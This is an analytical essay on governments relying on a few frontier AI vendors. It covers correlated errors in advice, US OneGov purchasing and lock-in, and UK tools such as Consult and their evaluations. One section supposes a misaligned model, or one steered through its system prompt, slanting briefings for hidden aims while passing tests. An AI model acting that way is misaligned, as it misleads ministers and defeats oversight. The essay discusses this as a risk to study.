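# Government reliance on a few AI vendors and the loss of independent advice

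## Officials, their advisers and the shared model

Governments in several countries now give their officials AI tools that summarise documents, answer questions and draft advice. Most of these tools run on a few frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, from a small number of companies. In the United States, a single purchasing programme covers the whole federal government. Over the same period, some governments have cut the staff who used to advise them. The concern is that advice from different departments may no longer be independent. When three departments make the same recommendation, a minister normally takes their agreement as a sign that the recommendation is sound, but it is a much weaker sign if all three asked the same model.

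### How advice reaches a minister

Suppose a neighbouring country reports foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle and pigs, and an agriculture minister must decide the same evening whether to impose an emergency ban on meat from that country. Delay could let the disease into the national herd, but a needless ban would raise food prices and invite retaliation.

In Britain the minister would normally base the decision on a "submission", a paper written by career civil servants. According to *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, a submission usually contains the reason a decision is needed, several options with their risks and benefits, a recommendation, and an annex of evidence. If the decision affects other ministries, the minister also needs their agreement, which is sought through a cabinet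 committee or a "write-round", in which the minister writes to the committee's members and they can object in writing. On the import ban, the trade department would bring up treaty obligations and the finance ministry would bring up the effect on prices.

Other people advise from outside this line of command. Special advisers are temporary civil servants who serve one particular minister, and the Institute for Government's *How can ministers bring external support into departments?* notes that they do not have permanent officials' duty of objectivity. Their contacts among politicians and outside groups let them test a policy and find risks in ways that permanent officials cannot. A minister can also telephone a veterinary scientist or set up a standing check. For example, Iain Duncan Smith, as work and pensions secretary, asked for a "red team" of outsiders to review Universal Credit, a large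 welfare reform. Legislatures employ their own researchers and committee staff, who can question the ban afterwards and whose jobs do not depend on the minister.

Governments consult so many people partly because those people know different things and partly because they question each other. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* describes senior officials and ministers asking drafters how they reached their conclusions, to catch mistakes and to bring out the trade-offs in a recommendation.

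There is also a statistical reason. Suppose each of the three departments has a one-in-five chance of being wrong about the import ban. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong about 10% of the time, and all three will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistake, all three will be wrong 20% of the time, and the minister learns no more from three departments than from one. Mistakes that tend to fall on the same questions and in the same direction are called correlated errors, and voting or averaging does not remove them.

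Independent counsel here means advice from people whose information, reasoning and livelihood do not all depend on one source. Human advisers have never fully met that standard. All three departments might rely on one laboratory's report. David Davis, a former Brexit secretary, complained to the Institute for Government that officials put layers of summaries on top of each paper, which he saw as a way of controlling information and debate. A shared model should therefore be compared with the partly independent advice that ministers actually had.

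### What a frontier model is and who controls it

The frontier models that officials use are large language models, programs that are trained on enormous amounts of text and generate an answer to whatever text a user enters. Three things shape the answer or limit its use, and different people control them.

The first is the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. For most frontier models, the developer keeps the weights private, and customers send questions to computers run by the developer or a cloud company. Some developers publish their weights. The Swiss government's GovGPT, for instance, runs on Meta's openly released LLaMA model, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an April 2026 study by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that works in Germany and Switzerland. The company that supplies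 a model to government is its vendor, whether it developed the model or resells it.

Both a vendor and its customers can also change what officials read by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's own apps use one to supply current information and encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually, and that the company changes it from time to time. Those changes do not affect customers who connect their own software to the model through an API, an interface between programs. Such customers can write their own system prompt. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, did so when it built USAi, a shared AI platform for federal agencies.

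A usage policy sets out what a vendor's customers may do with its model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats it as separate from the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who built the application, then the user's. An official typing a question therefore ranks last, but can still change many of the defaults by asking explicitly.

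Officials use models in roughly three ways. The simplest is a chat window. USAi offers one with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and lets the user put the same question to several of them. The second is a tool inside ordinary document work. Redbox, a British government assistant that has since closed, let officials upload papers for summary, and GSA lists automated drafting of purchasing documents among the uses of its API. The third is an agent, a system that carries out several steps towards a goal. The Institute for Government gives the example of one that searches for information on benefits reform and then writes a first draft of a submission. With each step from chat to agent, officials see less of how material is selected and discarded. They also may not be able to tell from a tool's name whose model they are using, since Redbox was partly a wrapper around models from OpenAI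 and Anthropic.

### The concern as a chain

In the import ban example, an official in each of the three departments asks the same model for a briefing, edits the answer and sends it up under the department's own letterhead. All three papers recommend an immediate ban, so the minister sees three departments in agreement. But the papers all rely on the same wrong figure for how long the virus survives in chilled meat.

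AlgorithmWatch says that apparent consensus may only be convergence among chatbot answers if officials prompt in similar ways. The Gradient Institute (2026) also warns that when several AI agents check one another, their agreement can be "an artefact of shared vulnerability rather than correctness".

For this to become a serious problem for a government, five things have to hold:

1. Many officials use the same few models.
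2. The models' errors or aims are shared.
3. The advice moves the user.
4. Nobody independent catches the result.
5. The government cannot easily switch.

Any of these links can fail, and each needs its own test. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found evidence for the second link but not the third. Forecasting errors were strongly correlated across three older models from different companies, but he detected no influence of the models on human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus after ChatGPT became available. The test was too weak to rule out a modest effect, and these forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

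The first link is easy to overstate, because officials can have access to an AI tool without using it, and can use it without relying on it. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) reproduces a British ministerial answer from June 2026, under which ministers, special advisers and officials may use only the AI tools that their department has approved. At the culture department, that means a version of Google's Gemini. Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that 27% of respondents to the 2025 civil service survey thought AI saved them an hour or more a week, but this is their own estimate and could reflect help with emails as easily as with policy advice. Official lists of approved tools can also miss use. In Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* one interviewee,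 David Black, says that many civil servants use ChatGPT on their own phones. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts, while his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had used none in his official function.

The second link would fail if the departments' models erred differently. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues gave several models the same checklist and a Biden-era rule on exports of advanced AI. ChatGPT and Claude picked out the rule's cybersecurity safeguards and audit mechanisms, while Grok treated it primarily as an export control. Departments with different vendors might therefore get different emphases, but their models could still make the same mistakes. *Correlated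 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Three departments using the same model may still get different answers. AlgorithmWatch asked a model for replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and the other from the office of a centre-right one. Each reply had to include a judgement on which position the evidence better supported. The first favoured strong regulation and the second favoured caution, both with "medium confidence". The test was small, and AlgorithmWatch found other cases with no such reversal. The two emails also expressed opposite worries, so the politician's name may not have caused the switch. If the pattern is common, advice on the import ban could go wrong in another way. The trade department, worried about retaliation,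 could get a briefing against the ban while the agriculture department gets one in favour. The minister would see a disagreement that came from how each official phrased the question, not from separate reviews of the evidence.

A better model would not necessarily solve the problem. Computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, show that this can lower the overall quality of a group's decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. They study how applicants are screened, for instance by employers and lenders who each make their own decisions. Three departments feeding into one decision is a different structure, so the result suggests a similar risk but does not prove it.

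Anecdotes point both ways on the third link, whether advice changes decisions. In November 2026 a newspaper published photographs of a Downing Street aide asking ChatGPT how to make a prime minister's speech more emotive. The government replied that none of the suggestions reached the final text, according to The Straits Times' *PM's speeches are mostly all his own work, says UK government*. On the other side, observers who worked backwards from the Trump administration's tariffs of April 2025 arrived at a formula that several chatbots also produced when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch, which recounts the episode, concedes that nobody can prove the chatbots influenced the tariffs. Neither case shows how often advice changes a decision.

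The fourth link breaks if, say, a virologist in the agriculture department reads the draft and knows that the survival figure is wrong. Whether such a person sees it depends on staffing and procedure. Thomas (2026) reports in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that Britain's Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. That may catch a false figure in one paper, but it is poorly suited to catching the same figure in three because, as AlgorithmWatch points out, a person reviewing one document cannot see convergence across users. Checking may also weaken over time. Spotting a plausible mistake takes knowledge of the field, and the Institute for Government observes that junior officials have tended to build that knowledge by gathering and summarising evidence, which is the work that models do fastest.

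The first four links are enough to produce one bad import ban, and the fifth determines whether the fault persists after somebody has found it. USAi advertises a single connection to many models so that agencies can choose among them "without being locked into a single provider's platform". If that works as advertised, agencies can change models with little technical work. Going back to human advice may be harder, and *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymakers, lists deskilling and dependency among the risks that build up over time.

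### Three sources of harm

The wrong figure could have got into the three briefings in different ways. The most ordinary is an unintended shared error, where the model either repeated an outdated estimate from its training text or produced a plausible number with no basis.

Someone could also steer the model deliberately. A vendor with a commercial interest in the meat trade could adjust the model or its system prompt to play down the risk. A foreign government could press a vendor to do the same, and the minister's own government could do it through the system prompt, which it may write for its officials. An intruder who got into a shared platform could reach all three departments at once. OpenAI has pledged never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The pledge covers only one vendor, and an agency that uses the model through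 an API also has to trust whoever writes the system prompt.

The remaining possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI acknowledges a milder, related problem, in which a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. A fully misaligned model would slant the briefings towards a choice that served some aim of its own. Whether any model that governments use would do this is a separate and much more contested question.

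Researchers can measure ordinary error by giving models thousands of questions with known answers. Those scores might not reveal steering or misalignment, which could affect only the few questions where the outcome bears on somebody's interests or the model's own goals. A model that passed every test on animal disease could still give the minister bad advice on the night of the ban.

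## Government-wide AI purchasing in the United States

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates AI prices for the whole federal government and publishes the terms, so the United States is a good place to check whether many officials use the same few models. GSA's first deals made several frontier models almost free for a year, which gave vendors a chance to become hard to replace before agencies had to pay much.

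### From a catalogue listing to a $1 price

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a catalogue of contracts called the Multiple Award Schedule. GSA agrees terms and prices with each supplier once, and any federal agency can then order at those prices. On 5 August 2025, GSA announced that it had added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the schedule.

The supplier in such a contract is often a reseller. Agencies order ChatGPT and Claude through Carahsoft, whose contract also covers products from hundreds of other companies. ChatGPT had been on Carahsoft's list since June 2024, according to *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contracts. The main change in August 2025 was the price. On 6 August, GSA announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year, which it arranged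 by amending Carahsoft's price list. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) describes the offer as open to everyone who works in the executive branch.

Anthropic matched the $1 price, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency later that month. Reports differ on whether Anthropic charged $1 per agency or per user. *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) gives the price per user. Even at that rate, access for 3.5 million people would cost only $3.5 million.

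All of these deals are part of OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide software agreements, which began in April 2025. Its premise is that the government gets better prices when it bargains as one customer. In Fox Business' *Trump administration strikes deal with Google to use AI platform*, Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, described it as using "the federal wallet as one negotiating leverage point". He expected agencies to begin with help desks and call centres and move on to AI agents later. Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, and xAI, which makes Grok, also joined at less than 50 cents per agency.

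Agencies can also use GSA's own software, instead of a vendor's product, through its shared platform, USAi. U.S. Digital Corps' *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* reports that the platform opened in August 2025 as a six-month trial. Agencies signed a memorandum of understanding, and GSA's team set up a dedicated environment for each one. USAi now charges agencies a platform fee and passes on the cost of usage.

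### From flat fees to metered use

The $1 deals were due to end in September 2026. OpenAI's replacement deal runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies will pay by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, at a 50% discount. GSA says they pay no platform fee and make no minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI also waived a monthly charge of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. The deal extends to state, local and tribal governments, bringing the number of eligible people to about 23 million.

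Anthropic extended its $1 offer by a month. On 27 October GSA then announced a 40% discount on Claude tokens, also with no minimum purchase, even though the company was in a legal battle with the Pentagon. Google has kept its flat price. FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reported that Google's offer lapsed on 15 November and that the company then extended it a second time, to 28 February 2027.

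The table gives the terms listed on GSA's *Buy SI* as of 25 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal pages now use for AI.

| Product | Price | Offer ends | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
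| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI, Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| USAi | Platform fee plus usage costs | None listed | Federal agencies |

Unlike a flat fee, token pricing charges the agency for every extra question, and an agent that reads hundreds of documents before drafting a page adds far more to the bill than a short chat. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the analyst firm Gartner's complaint that such costs are hard to predict because vendors do not explain clearly how they count tokens. Forrester, another analyst firm, warns that a few heavy users can run up much of the bill. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits.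 Some officials may therefore end up using the models less than they did during the trial.

### Access, use and spending

In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products. Those orders made the products available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. By September GSA put the figure at roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is slightly more than most estimates of the federal workforce, so the total may include contractors or count some employees twice because their agency ordered two products.

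OpenAI's figures do not make clear how many government employees use its products and how many merely have access to them. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the company had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government, but in its September announcement OpenAI said that over 1 million government employees had access. Neither statement shows how many of them ask for policy advice or how often they follow it.

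GSA's totals also do not break down orders or people by vendor, so they would be the same whether nearly everyone consulted ChatGPT or use was spread evenly over five products. The risk of a shared mistake is very different in those two cases. Better data could come from the USAi console, which gives agencies real-time figures on how their staff use USAi's models, and from token billing, which should record how much each agency uses each vendor, though not for what purpose.

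*Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, 2026) found that the money agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value, which includes work that agencies may order later, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of that potential value. The leading vendors were Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, none of which develops a frontier model. Most vendors (87%) held only one or two contracts, which Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) treats as a sign that the government is still experimenting.

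Federal AI spending is concentrated in one department and a handful of large contractors. But the OneGov deals add almost nothing to the spending totals. At $1 per agency, 120 orders come to $120, so a model could reach every civilian department without visibly changing the totals. The large contractors may also build frontier models into the systems they sell, in which case two agencies with different contractors could still be getting answers from the same model.

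### How a cheap trial becomes lock-in

Lock-in occurs when changing suppliers costs so much that the buyer stays despite a better offer. Suppose an agency's analysts use one model for a year at almost no charge. They save the prompts that work, connect the model to the agency's files and build an agent that drafts their briefings. Rebuilding all this with a rival and retraining the staff would cost $2 million. If the rival is $500,000 a year cheaper, the agency would save only $1 million over a two-year contract, so it stays. The first vendor could then raise its price by almost another $500,000 a year before switching would save the agency money.

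How hard it is to switch vendors depends heavily on what officials do with the model. In a 2026 commentary for Federal News Network, the procurement lawyer Michael Garland acknowledges that chats and documents move easily between platforms, but he worries about what agencies build on top. Fine-tuned models, which a vendor's system has trained further for one agency's work, do not work on another company's platform. Neither do custom agents or embeddings, the lists of numbers that let a model search an agency's files by meaning. An official who only uses a chat window would lose little beyond habits and a few saved prompts, but an office that uses agents to assemble its briefings would have to rebuild much of how it works.

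Garland also predicts "emotional incumbency", meaning staff will grow attached to a tool that flatters them and resist giving it up. This is plausible, but he offers no measurement of it.

The way agencies connect to a model also affects how easily they can switch vendors. The $1 and 47-cent offers covered the vendors' own apps and generally left out APIs. With APIs, an agency can keep its prompts and workflows in its own software and send each question to whichever vendor it prefers. Without them, staff build those prompts and workflows inside one vendor's app. USAi's API fills part of this gap. Garland counters that redirecting prompts is the easy part, and that nobody has yet built a way to move a fine-tuned system from one vendor to another.

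Something similar happened with the federal government's security software. ProPublica investigated an offer that Microsoft made in 2021, after cyberattacks on federal agencies led the Biden administration to ask technology companies for help. Many federal employees had Microsoft's G3 licence. The G5 licence cost nearly 60% more, and Microsoft let agencies try its security features free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them. Former salespeople said the company expected agencies to pay for the upgrade after the trial, because removing the software would be slow and expensive. They also said that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, later bought the upgrade. Microsoft's sales staff also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival products, and two competitors told ProPublica that they lost federal business.

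A low price alone was not enough. Microsoft had earlier offered a free one-year trial of a single auditing tool, but fewer agencies took it up than the company wanted. According to the former staff, the later offer succeeded because consultants installed the products and trained employees until the products were part of their daily work. OpenAI's new OneGov agreement also includes training and help with adoption. This support helps agencies use the tool well, but it can also make a trial product difficult to remove.

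Microsoft disputes ProPublica's interpretation, saying that agencies were free to choose other vendors and kept the upgrades because they worked. The Defense Department told ProPublica that it had tested products from several vendors and that the upgrade was crucial to its security. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name now works for a competitor. The renewals are consistent with either account, since agencies might renew because they were satisfied or because switching was too hard. The better evidence for lock-in is the former employees' description of a plan to make the software hard to remove before agencies were first billed for it.

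*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) presents the episode as a warning about the OneGov prices. Garland goes further and cites the Department of Veterans Affairs' April 2025 contract for Microsoft software, worth $4.65 billion, or $930 million a year. He suggests that a $1 deal could turn into something like that after 30 years. I would treat that number as an illustration of how far dependence can go rather than as a forecast. Microsoft's position rests on the files, macros and training that its customers have accumulated over decades, and frontier models have not been in use for nearly as long. Several vendors are also still competing for the same agencies.

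The first renewals do not settle whether agencies are locked in. In May, Smeltzer's office was still counting new orders, and by August she was warning that prices would "eventually increase". Prices for ChatGPT and Claude have now risen from about a dollar to roughly half the list price. Wilkinson says agencies are contending with dependency on promotional pricing. But neither new deal requires an agency to buy anything, so an agency that has built little on one model can leave at once. It would be much stronger evidence of lock-in if agencies kept paying when a rival was clearly better or cheaper.

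### The protests that GAO dismissed

Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the US Air Force, objected to the risk of lock-in within days of the first deals. He runs Ask Sage, which sells AI tools to the government, so it stood to lose business. On 15 August 2025 the company filed protests with the Government Accountability Office (GAO) against the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, and soon filed another against Google's.

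Chaillan complained that the deals lasted a year and that agencies had no idea what they would pay after that. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) reported that he also argued the offers broke rules on commercial pricing and competition, and that agencies would still have to pay the regular fees for secure access to the models. Ask Sage also objected that ChatGPT Enterprise lacked authorisation under FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme for cloud services. That objection has since weakened, at least for OpenAI, whose 2026 agreement includes models in FedRAMP-authorised environments.

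GAO dismissed Ask Sage's protests over the OpenAI and Anthropic deals on 18 December 2025 without ruling on their merits. GAO reviews how agencies award contracts, but generally not how they change existing ones, and GSA had introduced the $1 price by changing Carahsoft's contract. GAO makes an exception when a change goes beyond the original contract's scope, but only an actual or prospective bidder can use it. Ask Sage didn't qualify because it was a supplier that sold its products through Carahsoft. Chaillan told Washington Technology that the government was getting around competition through "exploitative loopholes" (*GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*, 2025).

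Under the ruling, a company that sells through the same reseller as OpenAI cannot get GAO to examine a price that could shut out competitors, even though the company is well placed to notice it.

### The case for a single buyer

Many agency technology chiefs see OneGov as an obvious improvement. Patrick Newbold, chief information officer of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, asked whether 50 agencies should each negotiate for similar services or one should negotiate for all of them. He was defending OneGov's cloud computing deals, but the argument applies equally to AI. Agencies have often paid different prices for identical software, and GSA estimates that OneGov can save them 70% to 90% on tools they already use, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. Brian Peltier, a technology official at the Social Security Administration, valued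 how quickly his agency could bring in new tools.

A cheap trial can also prevent bad purchases. Laura Stanton, now the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, said that agencies wanted to try the technology before starting a lengthy acquisition. An agency that finds a model useless after a year-long, one-dollar trial loses far less than one that finds out after signing a large contract.

GSA credits the AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, or around $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access, but its announcement does not give the baseline. If GSA compared the deals with list prices, the total includes savings on licences that agencies would never have bought.

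OneGov discounts can also lead to long commitments. The Department of Transportation chose Google Workspace, a package of email and document software, under a five-year, $89 million contract. Executives from Google and Carahsoft said the OneGov savings made the contract possible. The first users moved over in about 22 days, and the department expected another 50,000 workers to follow.

Mike Horton, that department's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, doubted that a general agreement could suit every agency's work. He also feared that an agency would struggle to hold a vendor to its obligations when GSA's contracting officers stood between them. GSA's Lawrence Hale replies that agencies still deal directly with vendors on support, and that GSA only settles prices, terms and accountability in advance. Even if Hale is right, an agency that reports a wrong answer to its vendor may not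 learn that other agencies have relied on the same answer.

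## AI tools and developer agreements in the UK civil service

The British government has signed loose agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and its own engineers build tools on those companies' models. In June 2025 it had no government-wide AI contracts like the OneGov deals in the United States and paid for models by usage through its existing cloud contracts, according to The Guardian's *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance* (2025).

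### What the agreements commit anyone to

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 13 February 2025 and published one with OpenAI on 21 July. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mostly about using AI to serve the public. The two sides will explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They will also continue joint research through the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models.

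Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), DSIT and OpenAI will look for ways to use advanced models throughout government, partly to help civil servants work more efficiently. The memorandum uses the words "may include" to introduce most of the specific activities, among them projects in justice and defence, training workshops and a new programme for sharing technical information.

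Both memoranda are "voluntary, not legally binding" and have no effect on future procurement decisions. Neither contains a price, a minimum purchase or a delivery date. They also don't require the company to warn the government before it changes a model, to keep an older version running, or to help a department move to a rival. A contract would have to cover these terms. The memoranda do not themselves create lock-in, because the government hasn't promised to buy anything.

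DSIT has since chosen Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Although the memorandum is not binding, Anthropic describes the project as building on it. The assistant will advise the public rather than ministers, starting with people looking for work.

The arrangement with Google Cloud covers training staff and replacing old computer systems. The UK government aims to train up to 100,000 civil servants by 2030, according to its press release of 9 July 2025, *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy*. The release's notes add that the arrangements "may be subject to future commercial agreements". Alliance News' *UK government makes deal with Google for free public services tech* (2025) reported that Google would provide technology for free.

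Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, defended the deal by making the same argument as GSA, that government should bargain as one customer. He also presented it as a way out of "ball and chain" contracts, in which suppliers make data hard to move and some then raise their prices. But officials who learn their skills on Google's products have a reason to stay with Google, just as the US government had a reason to stay with Microsoft once it used the company's security software.

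### Government tools on companies' models

Humphrey is a set of AI tools from the Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers. Global Government Forum's *Yes, civil servant* lists the original five tools. Consult sorts responses to public consultations, Parlex searches parliamentary debates, Lex helps with legal research, Minute transcribes meetings, and Redbox summarised documents and drafted briefings.

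Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns against AI companies' unlicensed use of copyrighted work, learned through a freedom of information request which models the tools used. The Guardian reported that Consult, Lex and Parlex ran on OpenAI's GPT models, while Redbox offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the official transparency record for Consult, DSIT lists the model as GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud but answers "No" when asked whether an external supplier is involved. That may be because government engineers wrote the software, but the answer could mislead anyone checking how many departments depend on OpenAI.

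DSIT built Redbox because departments did not have ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Microsoft's office software. At its peak, 5,330 officials used Redbox. Departments then got Copilot and similar products, often through software deals they already had, and in October 2025 the government said it would stop developing Redbox. The code is now public, so another team could revive it. Microsoft decides which developers' models Copilot offers, a choice that government engineers made for Redbox.

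*Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the UK government announcement explaining the decision, also cites a trial suggesting that Copilot "could save officials 2 weeks every year", or roughly 20 minutes per working day. It does not explain how the trial measured the saving. The Cabinet Office, citing its own user research, gives a larger figure of about three hours a week for Assist, a tool for government communications staff. Neither figure measures how much officials rely on a model's advice.

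Consult is still running on a small scale. By 2026 it had supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's digital roadmap. The government runs roughly 600 consultations a year. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* stated in September 2026 that the team was still testing Consult and could not take on new consultations. The government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027, subject to further testing. Officials piloted another tool, Parlex, in November 2025, and 400 users in 22 local authorities took part in a trial of a third, Minute.

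### One consultation from response to recommendation

In February 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, published 73 questions and invited anyone to answer. It received 50,114 responses. Only 1,769 came through its own website, email or post, while 44,199 (88%) came through two surveys that campaign groups had organised (Independent Water Commission, 2025).

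The Commission's staff used Consult to find themes in the answers that people had written in their own words. DSIT's record sets out how the tool works:

1. The model expands the consultation question with background on the policy.
2. It labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. It reads the responses in batches and lists the topics in each batch.
4. It merges those lists into a much shorter one.
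5. It rewords the topics in neutral language.
6. It goes through every response again and assigns topics from the final list.

In later versions, officials can edit the list before the last step. They then see how often each theme appears and write their analysis from that.

For the water review, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Policy experts separately read in full the long submissions from regulators, water companies and environmental groups, including many of the organisations with the most detailed knowledge of Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator. The Commission used all this material in its recommendations, and the government decided to abolish Ofwat. The government credits Consult with speeding up that decision, but there is no evidence that Consult changed it.

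### How a list of themes can shape policy

When asked which outcome mattered most to them, 361 respondents chose "other" and explained their answer. Nationalisation was the most common theme, appearing in 19% of these answers, followed by safe and clean water (16%), climate resilience (11%), holistic water management (10%), and regulation and accountability (9%). An official might reasonably tell a minister that public ownership was this group's leading concern.

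If the model had merged "safe and clean water" with "holistic water management" in step 4, and few people mentioned both, the combined theme would have appeared in about a quarter of the answers. Nationalisation would then have dropped to second place, even though the answers themselves were the same. Both lists are defensible, but the minister could not tell from the percentages alone that another list was possible.

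Officials can correct the list if they know what the decision requires. Consult's first live test was on the Scottish Government's plans to regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations (Scottish Government, *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*). *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes officials revising the themes over several rounds, for example by splitting a theme about all legally protected characteristics into one for each characteristic. The officials found the work slow and tiring, and the evaluators concluded that the process was too demanding to repeat for future consultations.

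A missing theme is harder to notice than a poorly defined one. Consult could label a response "Other" when its reason was not on the list of themes, but it did so only 47 times, while human reviewers used the label 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed a label meaning that the respondent had given no reason. Consult had apparently recorded some people as giving no reason when their reason wasn't on the list.

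The model may not be the only cause of these problems. Reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake or used it for any negative response. They later found that Consult's original, longer list had covered most of the missing themes, and said they should have changed the AI's themes less. Consult may therefore have dropped some arguments when it shortened the list, or officials may have removed them when they edited it.

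### Agreement with human reviewers

The evaluations measure agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepts, with recall (*R*), the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, then *P* is 1, *R* is two-thirds and the score is 0.8. The evaluators average this score over all responses.

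The largest published test covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. When a single reviewer checked a response, they left the themes Consult had assigned unchanged 73% of the time. Pairs of reviewers gave identical themes 65% of the time.

| Consultation | Consult against reviewers (F1) | Reviewers against each other (F1) |
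|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water review | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The government concluded from the water review that Consult was at least as accurate as people. But in the Scottish and benefits tests, reviewers saw Consult's themes before giving their own judgement. Leaving the boxes unchanged counted as agreement, even if the reviewer was just in a hurry. The median check took 23 seconds in the Scottish test and 19 seconds in the benefits test, although many responses were short.

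The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests how much a tool's score could depend on whether reviewers see its answers first. The department built CAT, which is similar to Consult, with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. CAT scored 0.75 against people who had assigned themes without seeing its answers, and 0.93 against people who had edited its answers. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers matched a senior colleague's themes 70% to 73% of the time, while Consult matched them 62% of the time.

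But reviewers did not accept everything they were shown. On responses from an online campaign about the benefits changes, Consult scored only 0.42 and 0.46 in the first round, slightly below the 0.48 that reviewers scored against each other. It scored 0.86 in a second round, which had one reviewer per response. The evaluation does not explain why the increase was so large.

The government also reported that Consult's results in the water review matched those of at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the two groups matched each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because its results could match either group's, while each group's results were compared only with the other's.

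An average score also does not show whether the mistakes lean in one direction. On one Scottish question, a single theme accounted for 84 of the 148 labels that reviewers removed, and another accounted for 70 of the 216 that they added. After these corrections, the two themes swapped first and second place. Makinson and colleagues consider the effect on rankings minimal because no theme on that question moved more than one place. That may be fair for many policies, but a minister who asked for the most common view would have got a different answer from the uncorrected labels.

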